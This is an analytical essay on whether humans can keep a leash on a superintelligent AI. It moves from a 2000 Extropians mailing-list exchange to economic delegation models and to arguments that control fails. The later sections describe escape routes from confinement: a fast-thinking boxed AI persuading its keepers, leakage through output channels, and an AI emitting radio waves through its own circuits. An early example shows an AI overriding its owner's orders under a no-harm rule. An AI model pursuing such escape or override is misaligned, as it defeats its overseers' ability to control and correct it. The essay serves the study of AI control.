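# Whether the less intelligent can rationally control the more intelligent, and the leash analogy for AI

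## The question and the leash as first put in 2000

Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked whether people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than themselves, and whether they would be right to try. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the question to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to become the dominant power on Earth and recommended destroying all of them. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Such a machine is now called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for reaching goals.

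In May 2000 three members of an internet mailing list discussed the question in three e-mails within twenty-four hours. Their exchange was informal and did not start a field of research, but it is still a good place to begin because it contains the main answers people have given since, in a sentence or two each, and the image of an AI on a leash.

### The exchange of 12 and 13 May 2000

The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them radical libertarians, who hoped to overcome the limits of human life through technologies such as life extension and machine intelligence. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates their magazine, which the philosopher Max More co-edited, to 1988 and their e-mail list to 1991. More wrote in a comment at Roots of Progress that the list's participants included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both became leading writers on the dangers of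 AI.

The subject of the leash came up by accident, after the death of Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist and well-liked member of the list. Others on the list were wondering whether a mind could outlive its body, perhaps on a networked computer. On 11 May a newcomer who posted as "altamira" and signed herself Bonnie joined in. She had been reading essays on the Singularity, the list's name for the rise of superhuman AI that then keeps growing. In *RE: Our friend Sasha*, altamira (2000) wrote that the essayists seemed to regard superhuman intelligence as a cause for alarm or sadness, but she saw a chance for a larger intelligence, of which human minds are fragments, to express more of itself.

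Michael LaTorra answered her the next day in *Consciousness and its vehicles* (LaTorra, 2000), which sorted opinion on superhuman AI into three camps. Yudkowsky and his fellow "Singularitarians" were in favour, since they expected the Singularity to end poverty, put society on a rational footing and defeat death. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whom LaTorra credited with the idea, stood in the middle, holding that nobody can know what a superior intelligence would think or want. K. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, was against. LaTorra introduced the leash to the discussion by adding in brackets that Drexler's camp opposed free superhuman AI, as distinct from "leashed" AI under human control.

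The sorting is rough. It fits Vinge's stated starting point, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". But Vinge had argued in 1993 that physically confining such a machine could not work, so he was not neutral about leashes. LaTorra invited Yudkowsky to correct the summary of his views. Those views have since changed a great deal, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, a report of a debate among old list members, places him among those who see advanced AI as a major threat to human existence.

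If people could harness AI systems, LaTorra sided with Drexler and wanted to "keep a lid on" them until humans could merge with the machines. But he doubted that anyone could keep a leash on them. If the leash failed, he expected the optimists to be right in the near term and the pessimists to be right over centuries, when the AIs would first cage humanity and then eliminate it. His only evidence was the fate of the Neanderthals at the hands of *Homo sapiens*, which he put as a question. He closed by asking whether the Singularity was good, bad or inevitable, and whether people were qualified to judge.

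In *RE: Consciousness and its vehicles*, a reply sent on the morning of 13 May, altamira (2000) gave the problem its lasting form by asking three questions about LaTorra's leash remark. The first was why a person would want a leash. The second was, "Would it be rational for the less intelligent to control the more intelligent?" The third was whether a superhuman intelligence could function at all in fetters.

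### The refusal that looks like mutiny

Altamira offered an example instead of answering her questions directly. Suppose the designers of the first AI give it a "meta-constraint" that it must not harm any human and must build the same rule into every AI it designs. Because the AI is more intelligent than its owner, it is also better at foreseeing which actions will end in harm. If the owner orders a service that the AI judges will harm him in the long run, the rule obliges it to refuse. But the owner believes he is acting in his own best interest, so he concludes from the refusal that the AI has mutinied or at least broken down.

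Throughout this story the rule has held, nothing has broken, and the AI has done exactly what its designers asked. The owner has still lost command of his machine, because the constraint worked.

Suppose the owner asks for a drug that he expects to cure him and that the AI expects to ruin his liver, and the AI refuses. If the AI is right about the drug, the rule is working as intended. If the AI has misjudged the drug, the refusal is a malfunction. If the AI has purposes of its own and wants its owner to stay weak, the refusal is mutiny and the medical reason is an excuse. The owner sees the same behaviour in all three cases, and he cannot tell them apart when checking the AI's forecast takes as much skill as making it.

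He therefore has to choose a general policy towards refusals. If he overrides them, he loses the rule's protection in exactly the cases where the AI foresees more than he does. If he accepts them, the AI decides what counts as harm to him and so governs that part of his life, which means a rule meant to constrain the AI ends up limiting him.

How far this goes depends on the wording of the rule. Altamira's version only forbids the AI to do harm, so it can refuse the order and then stand aside while the owner buys his drug elsewhere. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, introduced in a 1942 story, also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Under that clause the AI would have to stop the purchase. Jack Williamson took the idea to an extreme in his novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline. Its machines, whose directive is to serve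 people, obey them and guard them from harm, end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Altamira said that she had read only one of Asimov's robot books, long before, and guessed that he might have covered the problem. He had to some extent, because his Second Law requires obedience only where it does not conflict with the First, which means his robots would also refuse the order.

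The example is a good objection to giving an AI both a rule against harm and a duty to obey. The two will conflict whenever the AI foresees harm that its owner does not, which should happen more often as the gap in foresight widens. The example does not show that every limit on an AI has this defect. Designers could instead require the AI to state its warning and then obey. The owner would stay in command, but he could ignore the warning and poison himself.

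### Why Tymes expected leashes to fail

Altamira had treated the no-harm rule as separate from human attempts to control the AIs. Adrian Tymes (2000), replying two hours later in *Re: Consciousness and its vehicles*, pointed out that the rule is itself a leash. Whoever writes it into the first AI has already decided to limit what a more intelligent party may do, and has to explain why.

He then described how such a rule could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Some developers will build quick, cheap AIs for narrow jobs in which harm to humans seems impossible. They will leave out the rule because it seems unnecessary, and their systems will run slightly faster or use slightly less computing as a result. Later, somebody will adapt one of these systems to a different job because that is the cheapest option. The adapted system will still lack the rule and keep its small advantage,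 so it will outcompete the AIs that have the rule.

The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on malice or superhuman cunning. But it does depend on several conditions. The constraint has to make the system slower or more expensive, the people who adapt the system have to neglect to add it, and buyers have to choose on speed or price without caring much about safety. Tymes gave no evidence for any of these conditions. They are factual questions about how developers compete, and the answers could differ between industries.

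He next argued that even if an AI does carry the rule, leashes can break "if there is some benefit to the one who breaks them". He concluded that, rather than rely on a simple but imperfect barrier, people would do better to work with AIs so that the AIs know it is in their own interest not to kill humans. This advice fits the views of the Extropians around him, whose principles, as quoted by Goertzel, include a preference for "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion".

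However, Tymes's premise also applies to his own remedy. An agent that slips its leash when it benefits from doing so may break a bargain for the same reason, and whether it would benefit depends on what humans still have to offer. Members of the list had already disagreed about this. *Re: IA vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes an August 1999 exchange in which More maintained that even ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation, and a member called den Otter replied that he could hardly imagine why a being able to expand its own mind at will would need peers.

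The exchange seems to have ended there. The thread was mainly about consciousness, and the leash was a side topic. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Consciousness and its vehicles*, had answered LaTorra's first message without mentioning control, and when LaTorra (2000) wrote again on 15 May, in his own *Re: Consciousness and its vehicles*, he discussed frogs, economies and past lives. The exchange took up three e-mails in the old list's archive, which the post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

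The members already knew the topic, having debated the Singularity with Vinge in September 1998. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) wrote many of the posts selected from that discussion. A month before the thread, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) had raised similar worries with the wider public in *Wired* magazine, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. It is impossible to say who on the list first spoke of a leash. A member quoted in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) said that nobody archived the list's early years.

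### What the image of a leash takes for granted

In its general sense, a leash is a limit that a less capable party sets on what a more capable one may do. As in Tymes, the term covers limits inside the system as well as limits imposed from outside. Altamira's no-harm rule is an inside limit because it is built into the system's design.

Control is the ability to stop, correct or redirect an agent even when the agent would choose otherwise. People put a leash on something to control it, but one can exist without the other. In altamira's example, the machine keeps to its constraint but will not obey its owner's orders.

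The leash analogy assumes a holder, an animal that is stronger than the holder and has wishes of its own, and a tie that the holder can pull and the animal can snap if it lunges hard enough. Each of these features may be missing in the case of AI. A built-in constraint has no holder once the designers have finished their work, and no human takes part when AIs copy a rule into their successors, as in altamira's example. Some systems may also have no wishes that conflict with the constraint.

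The leash analogy is weakest on intelligence, which is the point at issue. A dog is stronger than its owner but less intelligent, so it cannot work out how the clip opens or talk the owner into letting go. Ordinary leashes work because the owner is the more intelligent of the two. In the case that LaTorra and altamira were discussing, the more intelligent party is the one on the leash. Experience with dogs therefore supports the claim that a physically weaker party can restrain a stronger one, but it provides very little evidence about whether a less intelligent party can restrain a more intelligent one.

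A list member made a different complaint in a later post, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, after somebody had remarked that dog bites are almost never fatal. With superhuman AI, this member replied, a single bite by a single dog would kill everyone at once. The post offers only an analogy, not evidence, for how fast and how completely one system could act. But it does bring out a hidden assumption that the first failures will be small enough to survive, as they are for dog owners, who learn from bites and buy a stronger lead or a muzzle.

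Boxing a system, which computer scientists call confinement, is a leash that works by isolation. It cuts the system off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as a screen on which it answers questions. A dog on a lead acts on whatever is within its reach while the holder watches and corrects it, whereas a boxed system does not act directly on the world outside. Its keepers have less to watch, but their control depends on the channel, because any useful advice that comes through it can also influence the people who read it. Confinement also gives up more of what the machine could do than supervision does.

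### Four questions in one

Answering altamira's middle question requires defining intelligence and rationality, and distinguishing intelligence from power. *Intelligence*, in this debate, means skill at the thinking that serves goals, such as predicting, planning and solving problems. Her own example depends on prediction. *Power* is the ability to bring things about, and it depends on money, position, tools and allies as well as intelligence. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has a lot of intelligence but little power. How easily intelligence can be turned into power is one of the main points of disagreement between those who think control is possible and those who do not. *Rationality* means choosing what serves one's own goals, given what one believes.

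Under the last definition, her question has two readings. It may ask whether people with human goals would be sensible to try to control a superintelligence. On this reading, who is more intelligent settles little, because a less clever person has good reason to restrain a clever agent with different goals. Or it may ask whether the poorer judge is entitled to authority over the better one. Her opening question, why a person would want a leash, also asks whether control is sensible, so it repeats the first reading. Her last question, whether a fettered superintelligence could function, and LaTorra's doubt that anyone could keep the leash on raise two further questions, making four in all.

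| Question | Where it appears in May 2000 | What an answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is control desirable? | altamira: why would a person want a leash, and would it be rational? | What the controllers want, and what the AI would do if left free |
| Is it feasible? | LaTorra: keeping a leash may prove impossible; Tymes: leashes can break | Whether the weaker party can notice what the stronger is doing and stop it in time |
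| Is it compatible with usefulness? | altamira: could a fettered superintelligence function? | How much of the AI's value lies in acts that the limit forbids or delays |
| Is it legitimate? | altamira: should the less intelligent control the more intelligent? LaTorra: are people qualified to judge? | Whose judgement ought to count, and whether the AI has interests of its own |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. LaTorra wanted control and doubted that anyone could keep it. Even a limit that holds perfectly can make the machine less useful. A writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, described this problem in 1966 by imagining a government that consults a superhuman machine. Restricting the machine's data would worsen its political and economic advice, but restricting nothing would effectively hand it control of the country. Cade expected rivalry between nations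 to push governments towards lifting the restrictions. His dilemma is a matter of degree, since a machine with part of the data may still give better advice than any minister, so the practical question is how much a given limit reduces performance.

Legitimacy is separate from the other three. A jailer may be able to hold an innocent man, and find it convenient, without having any right to do so. A lender may have a right to his money but no way to collect it from a debtor who has left the country. The mutiny example also raises a question of legitimacy that altamira did not pursue. Her rule forbids harm to *any* human, so the AI must refuse to give its owner a drug that would damage his liver, and must also refuse to poison his neighbour. The owner may respond the same way in both cases, even using the word "mutiny" each time, but he has a much stronger claim to overrule the machine when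 the harm would be to himself.

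## The case for keeping control

The best argument for controlling a more intelligent machine is that its goals may differ from ours. A person who lets it make a decision benefits from its skill only if its goals are roughly the same as his. If they are not, greater skill makes it more dangerous to him. The machine's intelligence is therefore a good reason to listen to it, but a reason to hand over control only if its goals are close enough to ours.

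How closely a machine's goals must match ours before we should let it decide depends on how much more it knows. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Alice can open a box, which holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he learns one of the values that the box does not hold. But opening it is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with even odds, and Alice does not know which. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should keep the decision, because she would earn only about 1.92 on average if Bob made it. If Bob had the same information but wanted exactly what she wants, she would earn about 2.33 on average by letting him decide.

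Bob's aims decide the result here, but his knowledge matters too. If he could see exactly what was in the box, Alice would earn more than 3 on average by letting him choose, even if his aims stayed the same. So the argument does not rule out giving a decision to an agent with somewhat different aims. People do this when they let a financial adviser who charges fees manage their savings.

Handing over every decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational for a person to let an agent decide every problem that might arise only if learning all of the agent's beliefs and values would lead the person to adopt the agent's preferences. The proof assumes that both are ideal reasoners with consistent preferences, but neither people nor current AI systems meet that standard. Herrmann and colleagues expect the difficulty to be greater with real systems, whose aims are harder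 to see.

Even a superintelligence could want control, because it would have the same reason as its makers to be wary of a stronger agent with different aims. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI could seize everything the first one has, so the paperclip maker does better to leave it off. This conclusion assumes that an AI cannot strengthen itself directly while keeping its original goal, and Gans leaves open whether that is true.

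### Wiener's slave and Turney's stepping stone

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, worried about this long before the Extropians did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common view that a machine must remain subject to people because people made it. He had modest evidence from checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat their programmers.

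Wiener compared the problem to slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help with difficult tasks, but also subservient, and Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

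He named no such Greek, so the example is a conjecture about history, but it does describe a real difference between having the right to decide and having effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call these formal authority and real authority, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. The Roman kept his formal authority, but if he could not judge his slave's advice on a contract or a lawsuit, he would usually follow it. The slave would then have the real authority, even if he never disobeyed an order.

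Whether this harms the Roman depends on what the slave wants. A slave who wishes his master well may run the household better than the master could, but one who is saving to buy his freedom may recommend the contracts that pay him a commission. Wiener's contradiction also applies only to complete intelligence and complete subservience. An owner who will accept imperfect obedience, or less help than the slave could give, faces a trade-off instead and may find an acceptable balance.

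A further reason for control applies even to a perfectly obedient machine. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the factory has made so many bottles he cannot sell that he goes bankrupt. He gave the factory the wrong purpose, and a more capable factory would have ruined him sooner. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene once a machine is running had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Keeping the ability to intervene lets people survive some mistakes in stating their purpose.

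These arguments assume that people want human aims to prevail, which some of the Extropians did not take for granted. Peter Turney, a Canadian machine learning researcher, responded to those who welcome machines as humanity's evolutionary successors in *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association. He argued that even if humans are only a stepping stone, "the stepping stone should not be trampled by careless feet". Someone who is glad for machines to inherit the Earth may still care what happens to the people living on it at the time. They may also care which machines inherit it, since most people who hope for worthy successors would not be content with a machine that only makes paperclips.

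Turney added that people may approve of a machine's goals but object to its methods. If a machine tried to end a famine by confiscating every farm, people might admire its goal but would still want to be able to stop it. His argument supports only some control, and he did not claim that people could achieve it. Like Wiener, he suspected that superintelligence is incompatible with subservience, though he left the question to further research.

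### The economists' model of delegation

Economists have measured the trade-off that Wiener described in firms and governments. They call the party that makes or carries out a decision the *agent*, and the party it acts for the *principal*. Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in 1977. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes its simplest version, in which the principal cannot pay the agent to behave and can only limit what it may do.

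Suppose that the right action for the principal is a number *x* between 0 and 1, such as the size of a budget, and that every value is equally likely. Only the agent knows *x*. The agent wants the action *x* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*. With a bias of 0.2, the agent always wants to spend 0.2 more than the principal would if she knew *x*. Her loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples her loss.

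If she ignores the agent, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12. If she gives the agent full freedom, every action is too high by *b*, and she loses *b*². She therefore does better to ignore the agent when *b* is above about 0.289, the square root of 1/12, even though the agent always knows the right answer.

The principal can also put a leash on the agent by forbidding any action above a cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the best cap is the action she would choose if all she knew was that the agent had run up against it. Let *k* be the value of *x* at which the agent reaches the cap. The agent wants *k* + *b* at that point, so the cap is *k* + *b*. If the principal knew only that *x* was at least *k*, she would choose the average of *x* from *k* upwards, which is (1 + *k*)/2. Setting the two equal gives *k* = 1 − 2*b* and a cap of 1 − *b*.

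When *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, the agent chooses the action it prefers, and the principal loses *b*² as before. When *x* is above 1 − 2*b*, the agent always chooses 1 − *b*, the midpoint of that range, so the average squared error is *b*²/3. Weighting each loss by the length of its range gives an expected loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3. For any positive bias, this is less than the loss from giving the agent full freedom, and for any bias below 0.5, it is also less than the loss from deciding without the agent's information. At 0.5 the cap is so low that the agent always chooses 0.5, which the principal could have chosen alone.

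| Bias *b* | Decide blind | Full freedom | Cap at 1 − *b* | Share of cases in which the capped agent gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0% |

Holmström proved that no other set of permitted actions does better than a simple cap in this setting. Later work suggests that a cap can also be best when some values of *x* are more likely than others. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which the best rule is to permit a single unbroken range of actions, which hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds that, in a related model with repeated decisions, a cap is best for almost all distributions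 of *x* when the bias is small.

The size of the gap in knowledge also matters. If *x* could fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the loss from deciding blind would be four times as large, and giving the agent full freedom would be better than deciding blind up to a bias of 0.577 instead of 0.289. A principal who understands less about her situation should therefore tolerate more bias. This favours giving a superintelligence more freedom, because it would presumably work on problems that people understand poorly, but only if its aims stay as close to human aims as those of a less capable agent would.

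A more knowledgeable agent is not always better for the principal. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the agent's bias is intermediate, she can do better with an "amateur", which cannot tell certain situations apart, than with an equally biased expert. If the bias is very small, she prefers the expert, and if it is very large, neither helps her. The result also holds in Holmström's original model, but it depends on which situations the amateur cannot tell apart, since the wrong gap in its knowledge would only make it a worse agent.

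### Why taking advice may not be enough

In the model, it is usually a mistake for a cautious principal to hear the agent's advice but make every decision herself. The agent knows that she will allow for its bias, which gives it a reason to exaggerate, so she can believe only rough statements from it.

With a bias of 0.2, the agent can credibly tell her only whether *x* is above or below 0.1. If she hears that it is below, she chooses 0.05, and if she hears that it is above, she chooses 0.55. When *x* is exactly 0.1, the agent wants 0.3, halfway between those two actions, so it has no reason to lie about which side *x* is on. With this advice, her average loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 if she gives the agent full freedom and 0.029 if she imposes a cap. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no statement is credible, so the advice is useless to her.

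*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to consult it and decide herself, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent that expects her to second-guess its proposals will adjust them, so she learns less from them.

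This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control AI by having a human approve each action, because such approval amounts to a veto. A cap is different because the principal fixes it in advance and then accepts whatever the agent does below it. Still, Dessein's exception may cover the case that worries people most, an AI willing to sacrifice human lives for its goals, because such an AI is surely in extreme conflict with its principals.

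The result about advice also depends on the principal being unable to check what the agent says. A mathematician can check the steps of a machine's proof and needs to trust the machine only on those she cannot follow. The value of a superintelligence's advice therefore depends heavily on how much of its reasoning people can verify.

### How useful a limited agent can be

In May 2000, altamira asked whether a superintelligence could function at all under restraints. In the delegation model, the answer depends mainly on the agent's bias. An agent with a bias of 0.2 and a cap at 0.8 gets its way in 60% of cases and removes about 65% of the loss the principal would suffer by deciding without the agent's information. An agent with a bias of 0.4 gets its way in only 20% of cases and removes about 10% of the loss.

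Ten per cent is not much, but the second agent is worth using only with the cap. Without it, the average loss would be 0.160, almost twice the loss from deciding blind. Even with a bias of 0.2, where an agent with full freedom would already be better than no agent, the cap improves the result for the principal.

The cap harms the principal when the right action is extreme. Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.4 and *x* is 1, perhaps because an epidemic requires the largest possible response. The agent knows this, but the cap holds it to 0.6. The principal accepts such errors because on average they harm her less than the agent's constant overspending would. If errors in rare emergencies did much more harm than the model's squared-error measure implies, she would want a higher cap, or a way to raise it in time.

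The model also assumes that the agent already knows *x*. Ball and Gao study what happens when the agent must make an effort to learn it. An agent with little say over the decision has little to gain from learning *x*, so a tight leash can leave the principal with an ignorant agent. They find that she may do best to forbid the actions around the one the agent would choose in ignorance, which gives it a reason to investigate. Under certain conditions she even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because she then loses less by punishing ignorance. Altamira's worry is more serious here than in the basic model, because a limit may also reduce what the agent learns. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the system decides for itself what to investigate.

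### When the cap can break

The discussion so far assumes that the cap always holds. The following calculation, which does not come from the economic literature, illustrates what changes if it does not.

If the principal uses the agent with a bias of 0.4 and the cap holds, the loss is 0.075, or 0.009 less than from deciding blind. If the cap fails and the agent does as it likes, the loss is 0.160, or 0.077 more than from deciding blind. The principal is therefore better off using the agent only if the cap fails less than about 10% of the time.

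This failure is mild, since the agent only overspends by its usual amount. If a failure instead caused a loss of 10, which is 120 times the loss from deciding blind and represents a disaster outside the model's normal scale, the cap would have to fail less than about 0.09% of the time, or roughly once in 1,150 uses. If the disaster were ten times worse, the acceptable failure rate would be about a tenth of that.

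The leash can be less reliable when the agent's aims are closer to its controller's. With a bias of 0.2, a mild failure matters little because the agent is worth using even when uncontrolled. A failure that causes a loss of 10 is acceptable up to about 0.54% of the time, six times as often as with the more biased agent.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how bad it is to do without the agent. The optimists LaTorra described in May 2000 expected superhuman AI to end poverty and defeat death. Anyone who agrees with them will think it much worse to go without such an AI, and should accept a higher risk of failure to have it. Two people may therefore agree about how reliable a leash is and still disagree about whether to use the AI.

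### What the model takes for granted

In the basic model the principal knows the agent's bias exactly, which Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. A mistake about the bias can leave her worse off than if she had never used the agent. If she thinks the bias is 0.2 when it is 0.4, she will set the cap at 0.8 instead of 0.6, and her average loss will be 0.088, slightly more than without the agent. Such mistakes may be common. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) examines two of them, anthropomorphic projection and self-projection, in people who delegate to AI. As the names suggest, a user may expect the system to choose as people in general would, or as he would himself.

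The principal can manage with less information, but her protection is then weaker. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that she does not know how often each value of *x* will arise and wants to limit her worst-case loss. A fixed cap no longer helps her, because when *x* is 0, an agent with a bias of 0.4 still chooses 0.4, well below the cap, and she still loses 0.160. For any bias up to 0.5, no fixed limit gives her a better guarantee than letting the agent choose freely.

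She can do better by choosing the limits at random. He and his colleagues give an example with a bias of 0.5, where the best fixed rule leaves her with a worst-case loss of 0.250. If she instead orders the action 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1, her worst expected loss falls to 0.188. This works because the order protects her when *x* is low and the agent's discretion does so when *x* is high.

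The best rule of this kind always permits one low default action and always forbids the actions just above it. Beyond that gap, it may allow the agent a range of higher actions whose limits vary at random. The gap prevents the agent from drifting upwards in small steps, since it must either stay at the default or make a large jump. With a bias of 0.4, the rule reduces the worst expected loss from 0.160 to about 0.126. It remains the best rule even if the principal doesn't know the exact bias in the AI's aims, provided she knows its direction and is sure of an upper limit on it.

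*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops even the upper limit on how far the AI's aims can differ from the decision-maker's. The AI may share her aims completely or want to do her as much harm as possible, and she cannot tell which. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit from a risky treatment, and she gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats wrongly. Without the AI, she treats nobody and scores 0. She then gives the AI information that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks it which patients need the treatment.

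At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this truthfully, and she scores 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile AI tells her that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This matches her own figure of 40% overall, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group, although none of them needed it, and scores −0.6.

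The doctor's only protection is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and she gives the AI information that singles out 1% of them, it can cause her to mistreat at most that 1%. Fudenberg and Liang find that a decision-maker who gives enough weight to the worst case should tell the AI nothing. Keeping control would then mean hardly using the AI, at least until people know more about its aims.

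Holmström's principal also knows every action the agent might take, since all the actions lie on a single line. A superintelligence would probably have options its principals had never thought of. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of options open to an agent its *reach*, and point out that greater reach can help or harm the principal. If even the worst of the agent's options is better for the principal than the best of her own, she should delegate to it even if it is trying to harm her. But greater reach may also include much worse options, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating people, and a principal cannot cap an action she has not imagined.

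The most important assumption is that the limits hold. If an agent in the model wants 0.9 and the cap is 0.6, it chooses 0.6. It cannot remove the cap, conceal what it has done or persuade the principal to raise the cap. Later researchers used a model called the off-switch game to study the separate problem of whether an agent would want to resist correction.

Gans accepts that controlling a superintelligence is a version of the principal-agent problem but doubts that economists' tools are adequate. In his account, people lose control when an AI has different interests from theirs, wants more resources than they and anyone weaker have, and is more powerful than they are. The delegation model accounts for different interests but gives the principal all the power to set limits. Gans argues that the only sure way to prevent a powerful agent from doing harm is to take away its ability to act,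 which for a superintelligence means not creating it.

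## The case that control will fail

The delegation model assumes that a limit set by the principal will hold. Many people who worry about superintelligence think a limit on a superintelligent AI would not. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records four speakers using the same chain. They argue that AI will overtake human intelligence, that a vastly more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and that humans therefore cannot control such an AI. The last step needs more support, because a chess master in a police cell may outwit the constable in conversation and still be unable to open the door.

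The argument that control will fail is incomplete without an explanation of how the more intelligent party escapes. It may have far more time to think than its keepers, they may have to loosen its confinement to get any use from it, or it may talk them into releasing it. Some writers have also tried to prove that containment is impossible whatever the method of escape.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

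Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then safely examine and use their results. In reply, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over some years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. In a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote only of "a way to escape".

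The prisoner thinks a million times faster than his masters, so he lives through a year in about 32 seconds of their time. Ten years of plotting would take him just over five of their minutes. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, used the same factor in September 2000. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Leitl, 2000), he estimated that if somebody sped him up a million times and gave him a day, he would experience almost 3,000 years (a million days is about 2,738 years).

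The arithmetic is sound, but it gives only the time available for planning an escape. The argument also assumes that more time brings more insight. Vinge himself doubted this, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. He called speed alone "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity", a better kind of thinking, was the more useful guide to the future. His prisoner has only the weak kind. But a human mind, unlike a dog's, could probably make a lot of progress over centuries in subjects such as mathematics that need no new facts.

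To escape from a particular jail, the prisoner needs facts about it, and he can learn them from his masters only as fast as they reply. If a master takes one minute to read a message and type an answer, the prisoner waits almost two years for it. After an hour of the masters' time, he has had 114 years to think and has received 60 replies. Whether he can then work out what would persuade his guards depends mostly on what he knew at the start. Leitl assumed "full access to the world's information", so his calculation describes an unconfined AI. But developers train today's language models on a large share of the text that people have published, so a model confined after training would already have most of that information.

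Vinge's story also assumes that the masters leave the prisoner running. The keepers of a computer can pause it between questions. To give a mind that thinks a million times faster than they do one day of thought per question, they can run it for 0.086 seconds at a time. They would lose much of the benefit of a fast machine, and a rival who did not ration thinking time would get more from a similar one.

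One version of the speed argument does not assume that the AI plots to escape. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, compares humanity to a chief executive whose growing company runs at fifty times her speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive". In his retelling (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*), the staff mean well but cannot keep waiting for her, so they develop procedures that bypass her until the company runs itself.

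A factor of 50 is enough here because the harm comes from delay. Like Wiener's Roman, the executive keeps her formal authority but loses real control, and she would lose it fastest by insisting on approving each decision. Standing limits, such as a spending cap that the company's bank enforces at the company's own pace, would serve her better.

### The prisoner in the salt mine

A machine is easier to contain if nobody wants anything from it. Leitl imagined a prisoner working in a salt mine who would vanish and start a devastating civil war if he touched a single grain of salt. The guards can try to keep him away from salt, but then he cannot mine, and Leitl asked why anyone would want to keep "such a dangerous, useless prisoner."

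The salt stands for contact with people and networks, which an AI needs to do its work. An AI that advises doctors, for example, has to receive information about patients and send out advice. Fabulich wrote in October 2000 that an AI with no means of communication is just a "giant space heater". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a completely leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

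Leitl added that the guards might not know what salt does to this prisoner. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, recounts an example from Bostrom. An AI with no robotic arms and no network connection might still produce radio waves by moving electrons through its circuits in particular patterns. Guards who had removed every cable could have overlooked the circuits themselves. A metal cage would block the radio waves, but guards can only block the channels they have thought of.

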